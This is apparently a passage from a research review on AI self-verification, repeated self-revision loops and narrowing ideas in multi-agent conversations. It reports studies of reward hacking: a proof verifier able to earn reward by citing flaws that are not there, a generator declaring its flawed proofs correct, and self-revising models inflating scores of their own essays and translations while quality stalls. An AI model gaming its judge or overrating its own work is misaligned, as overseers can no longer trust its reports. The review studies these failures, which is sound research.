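Shao and colleagues had mathematicians score a sample of machine-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and rewarded a verifier for predicting those scores. But a verifier could still earn the reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while citing flaws that didn't exist. So mathematicians also scored the verifier's written analyses, and the researchers used those scores to train a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. When they added the meta-verifier's ratings to the verifier's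 reward, the average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

The verifier then supplied the reward for training a proof generator. When Shao and colleagues simply asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore based about a quarter of its reward on the accuracy of its self-assessment, so that it earned some reward for admitting an error and more for fixing it.

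To keep the verifier able to judge proofs as the generator improved, the researchers needed new proofs with reliable scores. They had the verifier analyse each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check any flaws it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no flaws, the proof received full marks. This procedure replaced human scoring entirely in the last two rounds of training, and spot checks found that its scores agreed well with experts' judgements.

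The finished model solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. The same model wrote and checked all the proofs for these hard problems. It began with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks.

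This loop, too, was closed when it ran, but its judgement came partly from mathematicians. The last two rounds of training are better evidence for the optimists, since the system labelled its own training data without an obvious decline. But both models that did the labelling had learned from expert scores, and experts still checked samples of the results.

### Verifiers that learned from reference solutions

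Wu and Raghunathan replaced the experts with reference solutions. A model that can't find the flaw in a proof or calculation can often find it when given a correct solution to compare against. They used this to have one copy of a model teach another. The teacher was given the problem, the attempt and the reference solution, and wrote feedback. The student was given only the problem and the attempt, and was trained to produce feedback like the teacher's, so that it could work without reference solutions after training. They also rewarded the student for correct verdicts.

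They tested this with Qwen3-8B as both generator and verifier, on maths problems that it solved less than 20% of the time. After 20 rounds of revision, its accuracy was 20.6% with an untrained verifier and 27.4% with a trained one. Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large, scored 17.8% without a verifier. On a harder set, where Qwen3-8B had failed all 32 attempts at each problem, the loop with the trained verifier reached 5.5%.

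The contrast was clearest on the hardest science questions, where the model scored 1.5% with no verifier, 2.1% when it checked its own work without training, and 21.0% with the trained verifier. The generator was the same in all three cases, so the improvement came from the verifier. Optimists would expect this result, but the fully closed loop, in which the model checked its own work without training, gained almost nothing.

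In another experiment, Wu and Raghunathan gave the loop perfect verdicts on whether each solution was right and varied only the feedback. On the easier maths set, comments from an untrained verifier raised accuracy by 5.2 points over a bare statement that the solution seemed incorrect, and comments from a trained one added another 3.2. A good explanation from a judge therefore also helps the generator write a better draft, which the hit and false-alarm rates in the eight-draft example don't measure.

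They next trained the generator inside the loop, rewarding it if its final revision was correct. In one version, the generator served as its own verifier and never saw a reference solution. Across the two sets of maths problems, its accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8% on the first attempt and from 30.4% to 39.4% after 20 rounds. With the trained verifier, these figures reached 31.2% and 43.3%. Self-checking therefore came fairly close to matching the trained verifier, but the loop was still grounded during training, because the reward depended on comparing final answers with an answer key.

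Checking and producing may also draw on much the same skill. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that models trained only to check their own solutions to maths problems became about as good at solving such problems as models trained to solve them directly, and sometimes better.

### Judging research proposals

Unlike a proof, a research proposal doesn't contain everything a reader needs to check it, because its value depends partly on experiments that nobody has run. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can at least spot a badly designed study in advance. They took 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, removed the results and asked 12 models whether the planned experiments could test the hypothesis. The correct labels came from reviewers' soundness scores.

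The models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals on average, but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. The reviewers had seen the full papers, so they may have noticed flaws that weren't visible to the models. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the same text the models saw. By those researchers' labels, the models still approved 64.8% of the unsound proposals. Favouritism toward their own work can't explain this, since the proposals came from papers that people had submitted.

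Telling the models to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong cut false approvals to 19.9%, but the models then approved only 36.2% of the sound proposals. The effect varied greatly between models. In the eight-draft example, a judge with Claude Opus 4.6's error rates would pick a right draft 37% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 50% with the strict one. A judge with GPT-5.4's error rates would go from 47% to 30%, because GPT-5.4 rejected almost everything under the strict prompt. A designer would need labelled examples to know which prompt to use, and a closed loop has none.

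A model choosing between two proposals doesn't have to decide how strict to be, but models have done poorly at this too. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers had preferred. Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the researchers' choice in 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Guessing would do as well as Fable 5 about 4% of the time, and Fable 5 was the best of many models tested, so luck may account for some of its score. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored close to chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of agents.

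These scores measure agreement with experts, who often disagreed with one another too. Researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. After they discussed them in pairs, their confident preferences matched those of researchers in a different pair 68% of the time. The benchmark kept only pairs of proposals with a large difference in score, which raised agreement further.

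One reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that the researchers and the model both had too little to go on, since the researchers spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal and the model used few tokens and had no web search. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. The test therefore doesn't establish that models can't judge research, but it gives a designer little reason to trust an unaided model to choose a research direction.

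Models also have plenty of room to improve at everyday research work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. A closed loop could close that gap only if its judge could identify which drafts came closer to the standard. If the judge rated its own model's output above better human work, the loop would reject the better draft.

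Models do much better at research when they can see results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. Across eight AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computation for its experiments as the best human expert to reach the same score, although the margin of error was wide. These results don't conflict with *TASTE*, because ranking proposals is a different skill. In *TasteVal*, a model can recover from a bad idea because the next experiment may show that it was bad.

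## Whether repeated self-revision makes answers better

A model that revises its own answer without feedback from an experiment or test may fix mistakes, introduce new ones or change only the wording. Researchers have argued since 2023 about which usually happens. Much of the apparent contradiction between early results arose because the experiments gave the revising model different amounts of information.

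### The early dispute

Madaan and colleagues, who introduced self-refinement in 2023, reported large gains on most of the seven tasks they tried. With GPT-4, evaluators preferred the refined version of a dialogue reply to the first draft 74.6% of the time. On a task that asked for text containing 20 to 30 given words, the score for including them rose from 15% to 45%. The share of programs that GPT-4 sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. But its accuracy on school maths problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%.

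Self-revision improved maths answers so little because the models rarely detected their mistakes. When ChatGPT reviewed its own solutions, its feedback was "everything looks good" 94% of the time. The gain rose above five points when an outside source told the model which answers were wrong.

Other researchers had reported much bigger improvements in reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), a different group from the Huang and colleagues who developed the sharpening theory, showed in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that those experiments depended on an answer key. After each round, a program compared the model's answer with the key and stopped the loop if the answer was right. The model therefore never had a chance to replace a right answer with a wrong one, so extra rounds could raise its score but not lower it.

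They ran the same kind of loop with and without the key, for up to two rounds:

| Model and questions | First answer | Revised, with the key | Revised, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, questions combining several facts | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
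| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, questions combining several facts | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Random guessing can look like self-correction when the answer key shows which answers are wrong. The common-sense questions have five options. If GPT-3.5 had replaced each wrong answer with a random guess from the other four, and guessed again if that was wrong, it would have fixed half its mistakes on average and scored 87.9%. Its actual revisions scored 89.7%. GPT-4 would have scored 91.0% by guessing, compared with the 85.5% it reached by reviewing its answers.

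Without the answer key, the model's own review determined whether it kept an answer, and that review was often wrong. In one problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5, and the task is to find how much he spends in 30 days. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75, but when it reviewed its work, it reported a mistake that wasn't there and changed the answer.

The wording of the request explains part of the decline. The researchers told GPT-3.5 to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. When they instead asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its score fell by only half a point (one question in 200) on both the maths and the common-sense questions. But with the same request, Llama 2 still fell from 62% to 41.5% on maths.

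Huang and colleagues also pointed out that the extra model calls revision requires could be used in other ways. One round takes three calls, one each for an answer, a critique and a new answer. When they instead used three calls to generate independent answers and took a vote, the maths accuracy of a slightly older version of GPT-3.5 rose from 76.7% to 82.5%.

Their last objection concerned the first prompt. In the task with 20 to 30 given words, Madaan and colleagues' first prompt hadn't made clear that the text must include every word, and the model learned this only from the feedback. With the requirement stated at the start, GPT-3.5 scored 81.8% on its first attempt, better than the 67% Madaan and colleagues had reported after revision. Revising the better drafts lowered the score to 75.1%. Unclear first prompts may also explain some of the other gains from self-refinement, but Huang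 and colleagues tested only this task.

### The arithmetic of over-correction

Revision raises accuracy only if it fixes more wrong answers than it breaks right ones. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × b

Suppose a model's revisions fix 30% of wrong answers and break 5% of right ones. For 1,000 questions, the result depends on how good the first answers were:

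| Accuracy of first answers | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 25 | +12.5 points |
| 80% | 60 | 40 | +2.0 points |
| 90% | 30 | 45 | −1.5 points |
| 96% | 12 | 48 | −3.6 points |

In every row, the model fixes the same fraction f of wrong answers and breaks the same fraction b of right ones. Revision lowers accuracy in the last two rows because there are few wrong answers to fix and many right ones to break. It breaks even when accuracy before revision is f / (f + b), which is 85.7% here.

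Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted how many wrong answers 29 open models fixed and how many right answers they broke when revising. Llama-3.1-8B on school maths and Llama-3.1-70B on yes-or-no questions about a passage both fixed 35% of their wrong answers. The 8B model broke 19.1% of its right answers, and the 70B model only 5.4%. Yet the 8B model's accuracy rose by 25.5 points while the 70B model's fell by 1.1, because the 8B model started with 1,089 wrong answers and 230 right ones, and the 70B model with 349 wrong and 2,921 right.

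The small model's starting accuracy of 17.4% is suspiciously low, though. In *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), the same model solved 46.4% of much harder competition problems on the first attempt. Part of its 25-point gain therefore probably comes from a poor first attempt, much like the gain from the vague prompt in the word task.

The same arithmetic predicts what happens over many rounds. If f and b stay constant, accuracy moves toward the break-even point L = f / (f + b), wherever it started. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the formula:

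accuracy after t rounds = L + (1 − f − b)^t × (a − L)

With the rates above, a model that starts at 50% accuracy rises to 62.5%, 70.6% and 75.9% over three rounds. A model that starts at 96% falls to 92.4%, 90.1% and 88.5%. Both approach 85.7% wherever they start, much as the chains of learners ended up with languages that didn't depend on the first speaker's.

In practice, the rates don't stay constant. The theory applies the formula to each question separately because a model may easily fix one mistake and never fix another. Across a set of questions, the easy repairs tend to come first, so later rounds fix less. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) also measures the two rates separately and describes a similar model of repeated revision by Liu and Meng (2026), whose experiments included commercial systems.

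Stronger models may also make mistakes that are harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors in the tests were calculation mistakes, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. A larger share of DeepSeek's errors came from setting up the problem wrongly or reasoning badly. GPT-3.5's correction rate reached 68% by the third round, while DeepSeek's levelled off at about 20% after the first. A stronger model has fewer mistakes to fix and may fix a smaller share of them, so it can gain from revision only if it rarely changes a right answer to a wrong one.

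### When the score rises and the work doesn't

Most writing has no single correct answer to check against, so a loop that revises an essay or a translation usually relies on the model's own score. Xu and colleagues tracked that score over ten rounds for six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini, Llama 2, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE. The models translated Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English, wrote text containing about 30 given words, and solved maths problems. Self-bias, the amount by which a model overrates its own work, grew in translation for all six models. It also grew in the word and maths tasks.

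GPT-4's attempts at the Yoruba sentence about formerly diabetic mice show how this happens. On this scale, 0 is perfect.

| Version | What the animals were | Human score | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes | −11 | −11 |
| First revision | four healthy rats that have developed diabetes | −12 | −10 |
| Second revision | four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes | −11 | 0 |

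GPT-4 also changed "he added" to "he clarified" and then to "he elaborated", but it corrected none of the errors in meaning.

A graduate student scored 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models before and after ten rounds of self-revision. The student's average score for GPT-4 went from −15.0 to −15.1, while the score GPT-4 gave its own translations rose from −6.9 to −0.5. For Gemini, the student's score fell from −17.3 to −18.3 and the model's own score rose from −8.9 to −0.7. The student's score for GPT-3.5 rose by 0.3 points, and by the end the model rated its own translations as almost perfect.

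Some of this increase would have happened even with an unbiased judge, because the loop kept a revision only if it scored higher than the previous version. If eleven versions were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the highest score would average about 1.6 standard deviations above the true quality. But selection can't explain the whole bias, since GPT-4 already overrated its first drafts by about 8 points.

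The revisions did make the translations more fluent and easier to understand, as measured by an automatic metric. In the word task, the share of GPT-3.5's texts that included every word rose from about 2% to about 20% by the fifth round, although the model's own estimate of that share rose faster. A missing word is easy to spot when most of the words are missing, but GPT-4 included every word about 40% of the time on its first attempt and had more trouble finding the few it had left out.

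Larger models were less biased. Llama 2's self-bias levelled off after the fifth round in the 70-billion-parameter version but kept growing in the two smaller ones. Accurate external feedback helped more. Xu and colleagues used another model that had access to a correct reference translation and reported the location, type and severity of each error, but not its correction. With this feedback, the human score for the mice sentence went from −11 to −2 and then −1. GPT-4 had been able to produce a nearly correct translation all along, but only with feedback that located its errors did it do so.

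The human ratings in that study came from one person. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, recruited 23 annotators to check whether something similar happens with essays. One copy of a model scored a college application essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, then another copy rewrote it, and the cycle ran five times. Three annotators rated each version using the same criteria as the model, and none saw two versions of the same essay. The loop always kept the latest revision rather than the highest-scoring one, so selection couldn't inflate the results.

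With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human annotators' scores, which fell in the last round. The annotators saw steady improvement only in grammar and punctuation, similar to what Xu and colleagues found for fluency. The effect was weaker with GPT-4. It still overrated its essays, but the human scores also rose in the later rounds.

Pan and colleagues also had a separate copy of GPT-3.5 rate each essay without seeing the conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The scores from the judge inside the loop differed most from the human ones when the judge and the writer saw the same history, and the gap was larger when they shared three earlier rounds instead of one. When one saw more of the history than the other, the gap was too small to be statistically significant, though with only 23 essays in each condition, a modest gap might not have been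 detectable. Still, the results suggest that showing the judge only the latest draft is an easy precaution. It removes some of the inflation in the scores without changing the model, though a fresh copy can still miss the same flaws as the writer.

### How many rounds to run

Most of these loops ran for two to ten rounds. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) tested four models over twelve turns on 50 problems each in scientific ideas, code and maths. Some prompts were vague requests to improve the work, and others were requests for something specific, such as faster code or a more practical idea.

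Code got worse almost immediately. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-20B passed the most tests on the first turn, when Claude's pass rate was 90% under one prompt, but their pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth. Under vague prompts, Claude's code grew to more than 40 times its original length. However, after the first turn the models saw only their previous output, without the original task. Revisions made without the task can easily fail the tests, so the decline is partly the loss of information that the closure view predicts. Code would probably degrade less if the loop kept the task in the prompt.

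In maths, accuracy rose over the twelve turns, from 32.4% to 45.2% for Claude and from 6.9% to 40.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the new correct answers appeared after the seventh turn. Asking the models to elaborate on each step worked best, with final accuracies of 76% for Claude and 82% for Llama. Asking for a different method was far less effective.

Gains this large are hard to believe. They would mean that an eight-billion-parameter model solved 82% of problems selected for their difficulty, more than Claude did. The solutions were graded by a Gemini model that had the correct answers, and it may have scored long, detailed solutions too highly. The result is still a reason to doubt that revision always stops helping after a round or two, since asking a model to write out the steps lets it work through more of the problem.

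When models revised ideas, the results depended more on the model. Javaji and colleagues measured the share of two- and three-word phrases in each response that were new to the conversation. By the twelfth turn, that share was still 84% for Claude when they asked for novelty. For Llama, it was below 9% whatever they asked for, even though its responses to the request for novelty had grown to more than 16 times their original length.

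Other studies mostly find that the benefit comes early. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy usually levels off after one or two rounds. Open-ended answers improved quickly and then drifted, with more and more right answers turning wrong, while multiple-choice answers hardly changed. In Madaan and colleagues' word task, the average score rose from 29.0% to 40.3%, then 46.7%, then 49.7% over three rounds, with each round adding less than the last.

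A designer could stop after one or two rounds, or stop when new drafts no longer change the meaning. The second rule saves computation, but a draft can stop changing while it is still wrong. *CoRefine* (2026) uses the model's confidence to control how long it keeps refining, and notes that refined code isn't always better than the original. Confidence is a risky signal if it rises with each round regardless of quality, as self-assessments did in the models Xu and colleagues studied.

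Zhang used small classifiers to predict, from features of the first answer such as the model's confidence, whether a revision would help. When Qwen2.5-7B revised every answer to the yes-or-no questions, its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.3%. When it revised only the answers that a classifier selected, accuracy rose to 86.0%. But for a Qwen coding model on questions about cause and correlation, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while revising only the answers its classifier selected produced no gain.

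Zhang treats the classifier results as exploratory because the surviving records don't confirm that every classifier was tested only on new questions. Training a classifier also requires questions with known answers, so a loop that uses a classifier depends on an answer key that someone supplied earlier, even if the loop runs without outside help.

Another approach is to revise several drafts separately and then take a vote. Bilal and colleagues had a model write eight solutions to each maths problem and put each solution through four rounds of critique and correction. Voting on the revised solutions instead of the originals raised accuracy on one set of competition problems from 29.4% to 58.0% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 49.8% to 56.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 79.0% to 81.6% for a Qwen model specialised in maths. No outside judge took part, so a closed loop can improve answers.

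Qwen2.5-1.5B still reached 55.6% when the researchers removed the critiques and just had the model rewrite its solutions, so the critiques weren't the main cause of the improvement. The method also makes 104 calls to the model per problem, compared with eight for the plain vote. Adding more votes to the plain vote might close some of the accuracy gap, although Bilal and colleagues found that extra samples mostly repeated a few lines of reasoning. Keeping the revisions separate probably helps too, because one bad revision then spoils only one vote in eight.

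### Models trained to check themselves

The models in the 2023 tests usually answered after fairly short reasoning. Developers have since trained models to reason at length first, and these models often revise their work before answering. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found self-correction in 21% to 55% of the responses of such "thinking" models, compared with 3% to 15% for similar models without that training. A thinking model's first answer may therefore already include several revisions.

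The 2023 finding no longer holds as a general rule for these models. Asking for another revision doesn't usually make a strong thinking model's answers worse and sometimes helps a lot, but the average gain on difficult reasoning questions is small. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models one round of revision without outside feedback. The table compares the strongest, Gemini Pro, with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and gives fixed and broken answers as shares of all questions.

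| Task | Model | First answer | After revision | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| Reasoning, open answers | Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9% | 82.3% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Reasoning, open answers | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.8% | 31.9% | 9.9% | 6.8% |
| Reasoning, multiple choice | Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 85.1% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
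| Reasoning, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Expert questions, multiple choice | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |
| Expert questions, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 13.5% | 11.0% | 8.5% |

Gemini's two multiple-choice gains could be due to chance, but its gain on open reasoning questions is more reliable and shows how revision can help even a strong model. Gemini corrected only 9.4% of its wrong answers on those questions, but it spoiled just 0.5% of its right ones. At those rates, revision raises accuracy as long as the model starts below about 95%. GPT-4 in 2023 spoiled right answers much more often on school maths, where two rounds of revision lowered its accuracy from 95.5% to 89.0%.

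The logic puzzles ask for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a list of conditions. Checking a combination is mechanical, even when finding one is very hard, and no model spoiled more than 2.1% of its answers on these puzzles. Stav and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easy it was to check answers in each part of the reasoning test. Revision helped more in the parts rated easier to check, with a correlation of 0.65. People who believe in the generation-verification gap would predict this.

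On the expert questions, some of the gain looks more like guessing again than correction. Claude Haiku abandoned about three-quarters of its right answers, but its accuracy still rose because it also changed so many wrong ones. If the questions had five options each, random guessing would be right 20% of the time, which is better than Haiku's first answers, so Haiku could have improved just by choosing again at random.

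*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested this more directly by telling models which of their answers to four-option questions were wrong. Guessing among the other three options would be right 33.3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model, was right 41.3% of the time, Claude 37.2% and GPT-4o 33.4%, while the Mistral and Llama models were right only about 17% of the time. Finding the mistake was therefore only part of the difficulty. The study also ran up to five rounds of revision and found that rounds after the first added almost no new information.

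Detailed feedback doesn't guarantee that a model will fix its errors either. In *CCTU* (2026), a test of whether models can use software tools while obeying complex constraints, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its errors after detailed feedback, but OpenAI's o3 corrected only 19%. Turning on thinking mode helped some models and made others worse, apparently because the extra reasoning took them further into the wrong approach.

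The results for smaller open models are less favourable. In Zhang's tests, one round of revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of the 28 with yes-or-no questions. Zhang also tried five wordings of the revision request on those questions with 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral wording lowered it least.

Models trained for longer reasoning gave mixed results. When revising answers to school maths problems, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output corrected 130 wrong answers and made 44 right ones wrong, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 and made 31 wrong. Phi was already right 92.5% of the time, so it had few errors to correct. It also ran out of room to reason on about half of its first attempts, so its result is a poor guide to how it would do with more room.

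The best results still come from longer loops with demanding checks. Huang and Yang's loop for Olympiad problems, for example, did far better than choosing among finished solutions. Stav and colleagues made no such comparison, so their results don't show whether reviewing an answer is a better use of computation than making a second independent attempt. Huang and colleagues raised this objection in 2023, and it also applies to many of the newer gains.

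## Whether narrowing comes from the models or from how agents are connected

A model revising its answer to a maths problem can go back to the problem, but agents that brainstorm or plan research have no single right answer to aim for. Their loop can fail without making a mistake if it keeps returning to the same few ideas. Researchers who studied such loops in 2026 found that agents explored a narrower range of ideas than designers hoped, but they disagreed about the cause. It could be the models themselves, the way designers connect them, or the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

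### Three agents with nothing to discuss

Kong and colleagues tested the models with almost everything else removed. They told three copies of a model, "You exist in an infinite space with no constraints or rules", and let them talk. They ran three conversations of 1,000 rounds for each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Shorter runs, mostly of 200 rounds, brought the total to ten models and 73 conditions.

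The embedding distance between each block of ten rounds and the first ten rose quickly, then levelled off. Over the last 500 rounds it averaged 0.192, on a scale where 0 means no change in meaning. As a check, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rated the similarity of 200 pairs of blocks without seeing the distances. Their ratings had correlations of −0.86 and −0.72 with embedding distance, so the distance seems to track meaning.

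The agents' vocabulary kept growing, and by round 500 an average conversation contained 3,572 different words. But drawing words at random with the same frequencies would have produced 3,382 by that point, so the growth is weak evidence that the agents still had new things to say.

Distance from the opening starts at zero by definition, and it can level off without the conversation narrowing, because many different ideas could all be about 0.19 from the opening. Two more direct measures show that the conversations did narrow, slightly by one and substantially by the other. The Vendi score for ten short fragments of text fell from 7.2 in the first third of a conversation to 7.0 in the last third. The other measure comes from a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. The effective number of topics in a ten-round block fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6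 in the last 100.

### How the agents compare with people

Kong and colleagues compared the agents with 2,000 Reddit discussion threads. This time they measured how far each message was from the first one.

| | Second message | 92nd message |
|---|---|---|
| People on Reddit | 0.690 | 0.748 |
| Language models | 0.283 | 0.458 |

People ranged much more widely than the models. But most of the gap was there by the second message, and it later shrank because the models moved further from their starting point than the people did. Strangers replying to the same post start far apart, while three copies of one model start close together. The comparison therefore shows that the models had less variety to begin with, but provides little evidence about how much variety the loop removed.

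A second comparison gave the models six questions from Reddit and matched the amount of text. The Vendi score, divided by the number of items, averaged 0.562 for people and 0.249 for models. Over the discussion, it rose by 0.025 for people and fell by 0.015 for models. A loop could explain only this difference in trend, which is small compared with the overall gap of 0.313. The Reddit threads also had more contributors, and adjusting for that reduced the gap to 0.225.

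### Attempts to keep the conversation varied

Kong and colleagues tried thirteen kinds of intervention. The table shows some of them, with changes measured against the standard set-up. An asterisk marks a change that the study found statistically significant.

| Intervention | Model | Change in distance from the opening | Change in distance between separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to avoid earlier topics | GPT-4-mini | +0.089 | −0.054 |
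| Brainstorming roles | GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.106* | −0.203* |
| Penalty for words that echo recent messages | Llama 3 8B | −0.034 | −0.106* |
| Three different models | Mixed | −0.011 | −0.086* |
| AutoGen, a framework for agent conversations | Phi-4 | +0.200 | −0.004 |
| Unrelated text every 30 rounds | GPT-4-mini | +0.052 | −0.017 |
| Training that rewards diversity | Qwen-7B | +0.403* | +0.259* |

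Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 expanded Phi-4's vocabulary about 36-fold, but its conversations' distance from the opening fell from 0.15 to 0.02, and the distance between runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02. At a temperature of 2, the agents wrote fragments of several languages mixed with bits of code. An embedding model probably represents such long jumbles similarly, so the low distances don't mean that the agents had settled on a single idea. Conversations generally moved most at moderate temperatures. Runs still differed at a temperature of 0 because each began with different names for the agents.

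The diversity training failed in the opposite way. At each step Qwen-7B wrote six candidate messages, and the training rewarded those whose meaning was far from recent messages, from the opening and from what the other agents were saying. Both distances rose sharply, but the transcripts had turned into nonsense. One run repeated "next step" in English and Chinese for long stretches. Each run repeated different nonsense, which made the runs look diverse. Almost all the movement came at the start. When the researchers measured from the second block of ten rounds instead of the first, the gain within a conversation fell from 0.403 to 0.094, and that remaining gain could be due to chance.

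The only part of that reward that encouraged the messages to make sense was a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A reward that also scored coherence might have worked better. The result is therefore evidence against one training recipe, and it shows that embedding distance is unsafe as a training target.

Some of the other failures are hard to interpret. The brainstorming prompt asked the agents to keep several research directions alive and gave them the roles of explorer, critic and "branch keeper", but it also told them all that they were AI researchers. That gave every run the same subject, which would make the runs more similar even if the roles worked perfectly.

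Another intervention targeted sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is speaking. The researchers altered Llama 3 8B's internal activity, cutting its preference for agreeable answers by 58%. When asked whether it agreed that 2 + 2 = 4, the altered model began its reply with "No". Yet conversations between altered agents narrowed as before, so sycophancy is unlikely to be the main cause.

Of these tests, adding the unrelated text came closest to opening the loop. It shifted the conversation briefly, and then the agents drifted back. However, the text appeared only in the prompt and never entered the agents' memories, so they had little chance to build on it.

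### Whether three runs are enough

Most of these conditions had three runs per model. That is too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

Kong and colleagues checked how precise their estimates were by running five models six times each. The standard error of the distance between runs averaged 0.066 with three runs and 0.033 with six. If two conditions have three runs each, the standard error of the difference between them is about 0.09, so the difference has to reach about 0.18 to stand out from chance. The usual distance between runs was about 0.28 for GPT-4-mini and 0.36 for Phi-4, so an intervention could raise either distance by half without being detected.

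The study's regressions have smaller errors, but they treat each pair of runs as independent evidence. Three runs make three pairs, and each run is in two of them, so one odd conversation can distort two of the three comparisons.

With instructions to avoid earlier topics, GPT-4-mini's distance from its opening rose from roughly 0.12 to 0.21. The probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance was 5%, which the researchers multiplied by six because they tested six prompts on that model. The resulting 30% does not count as evidence of an effect. With AutoGen, Phi-4's distance roughly doubled, from about 0.17 to 0.37, but this also narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance. Either result could be due to chance, and neither establishes that the text stayed coherent, but they are the obvious ones to repeat with more runs.

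What the 73 conditions do make unlikely is a large, easy fix that works on every model.

### Rare words and copying inside the model

Kong and colleagues also looked for a mechanism by tracking how long the rarest and most common words from the first 40 rounds of a conversation stayed in use. After 200 rounds, 92% of the common words were still in use, but only 17% of the rare ones were.

Some of the gap would appear even if the agents' habits never changed, so it may not mean that the tail is being lost. A word that someone uses once every 40 rounds on average has only about a 22% chance of appearing in any particular ten. Many words that appear once in the first 40 rounds are rarer than that and appeared by chance, so the expected figure is lower. The 17% may therefore be close to what a speaker with steady habits would produce, and a loss of rare words would have to show up as a difference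 from that baseline.

The other evidence concerns attention heads, the components of a model that draw information from earlier text. Some of them, called induction heads, help the model continue a pattern that has already appeared. If "journey" has usually followed "shared" in a conversation, then the next time "shared" appears, these heads attend to the earlier "journey" and make it more likely to come next.

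The researchers fed transcripts through Llama 3 8B and examined 759 moments when such a pattern could recur. The most common continuation so far was the model's top prediction 61% of the time. Its raw score averaged 3.9 points higher than the alternatives, equivalent to odds of about 50 to 1. The heads also attended slightly more to these earlier passages as the conversation went on.

A conversation could plausibly become repetitive this way even with only one agent, because each repetition makes the next more likely. But any good predictor should give a common phrase a high probability of recurring, and the researchers only observed the heads. A stronger test would disable them and check whether the conversation stayed varied.

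### Groups that write research proposals

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It attributes the narrowing more to the structure of the agents' interaction than to any weakness in the models. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who surveyed self-improving systems.)

The agents in the study, usually in groups of three, discussed a machine-learning topic for several rounds and then wrote a research proposal. They could search the scientific literature, so the loop wasn't fully closed. Each set-up was run in 50 separate sessions on each of 20 topics, and the study produced more than 10,000 proposals. The main experiments used DeepSeek-V3 for every role and varied the personas and the organisation of the group.

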